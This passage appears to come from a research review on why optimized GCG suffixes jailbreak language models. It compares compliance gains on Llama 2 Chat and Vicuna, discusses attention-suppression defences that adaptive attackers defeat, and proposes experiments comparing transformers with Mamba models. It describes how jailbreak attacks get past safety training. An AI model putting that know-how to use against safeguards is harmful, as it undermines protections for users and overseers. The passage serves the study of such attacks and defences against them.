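| GCG suffix | 58.0 | 80.0 |

Safety training helped far more against the readable attacks than against GCG. Compared with a plain request, a GCG suffix raised compliance by 55 points on Llama 2 Chat and 28 on Vicuna, although Vicuna had less room to rise because it already complied with half the plain requests. If weak safety training were the only cause, one would expect stronger training to help about equally against both kinds of attack. Optimized suffixes seem instead to exploit something that this training did not address.

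Attack success rates on attention models and Mamba models are only safe to compare within one study. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates from 23.7% to 88% for the same attack, GCG, on the same model, Llama-2-7B. Comparing an attention model from one paper with a Mamba model from another could therefore create or hide a large difference.

Ben-Tov and colleagues' suppression of the strongest attention contributions stopped most attacks with only a small loss of quality, so the attacks depend on those contributions more heavily than ordinary text does. If attention were a neutral route, weakening them should have hurt ordinary answers about as much as attacks. However, the attack suffixes came from searches against an unprotected model, and Hou and colleagues' defence lost most of its effect once the attacker adapted to it.

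Safety training also cannot explain why inserted tokens have so much control, because models without it can be steered too. Fort's models had no safety training, and eight tokens were enough, on average, to force a randomly chosen output token. Mamba-2.8b had none either, and a short phrase made it lose track of an abstract. Safety training determines which behaviour an attacker wants to break and how many bits it takes to break it.

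These explanations can apply to different parts of the same attack. The counting arguments apply to the choice of suffix from an enormous number of possible strings. Feed-forward layers turn the suffix's tokens into unusual vectors, and attention determines how much of those vectors reaches the positions where the answer begins. The later layers can then amplify the change, as the generic smoothness argument describes. Safety training determines how large the change has to be before the model complies.

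This combined account is easy to accept because it rules out very little. Researchers could test it by measuring how far a suffix moves the vectors at the template tokens, then applying random perturbations of the same size. If the random perturbations rarely caused compliance, the direction of the suffix's change would matter more than general fragility. A second test would give a transformer and an attention-free model the same training data and safety training, then run the same suffix search against each for the same number of steps. Equal success rates would mean that softmax attention is at most one of several sources of the vulnerability.
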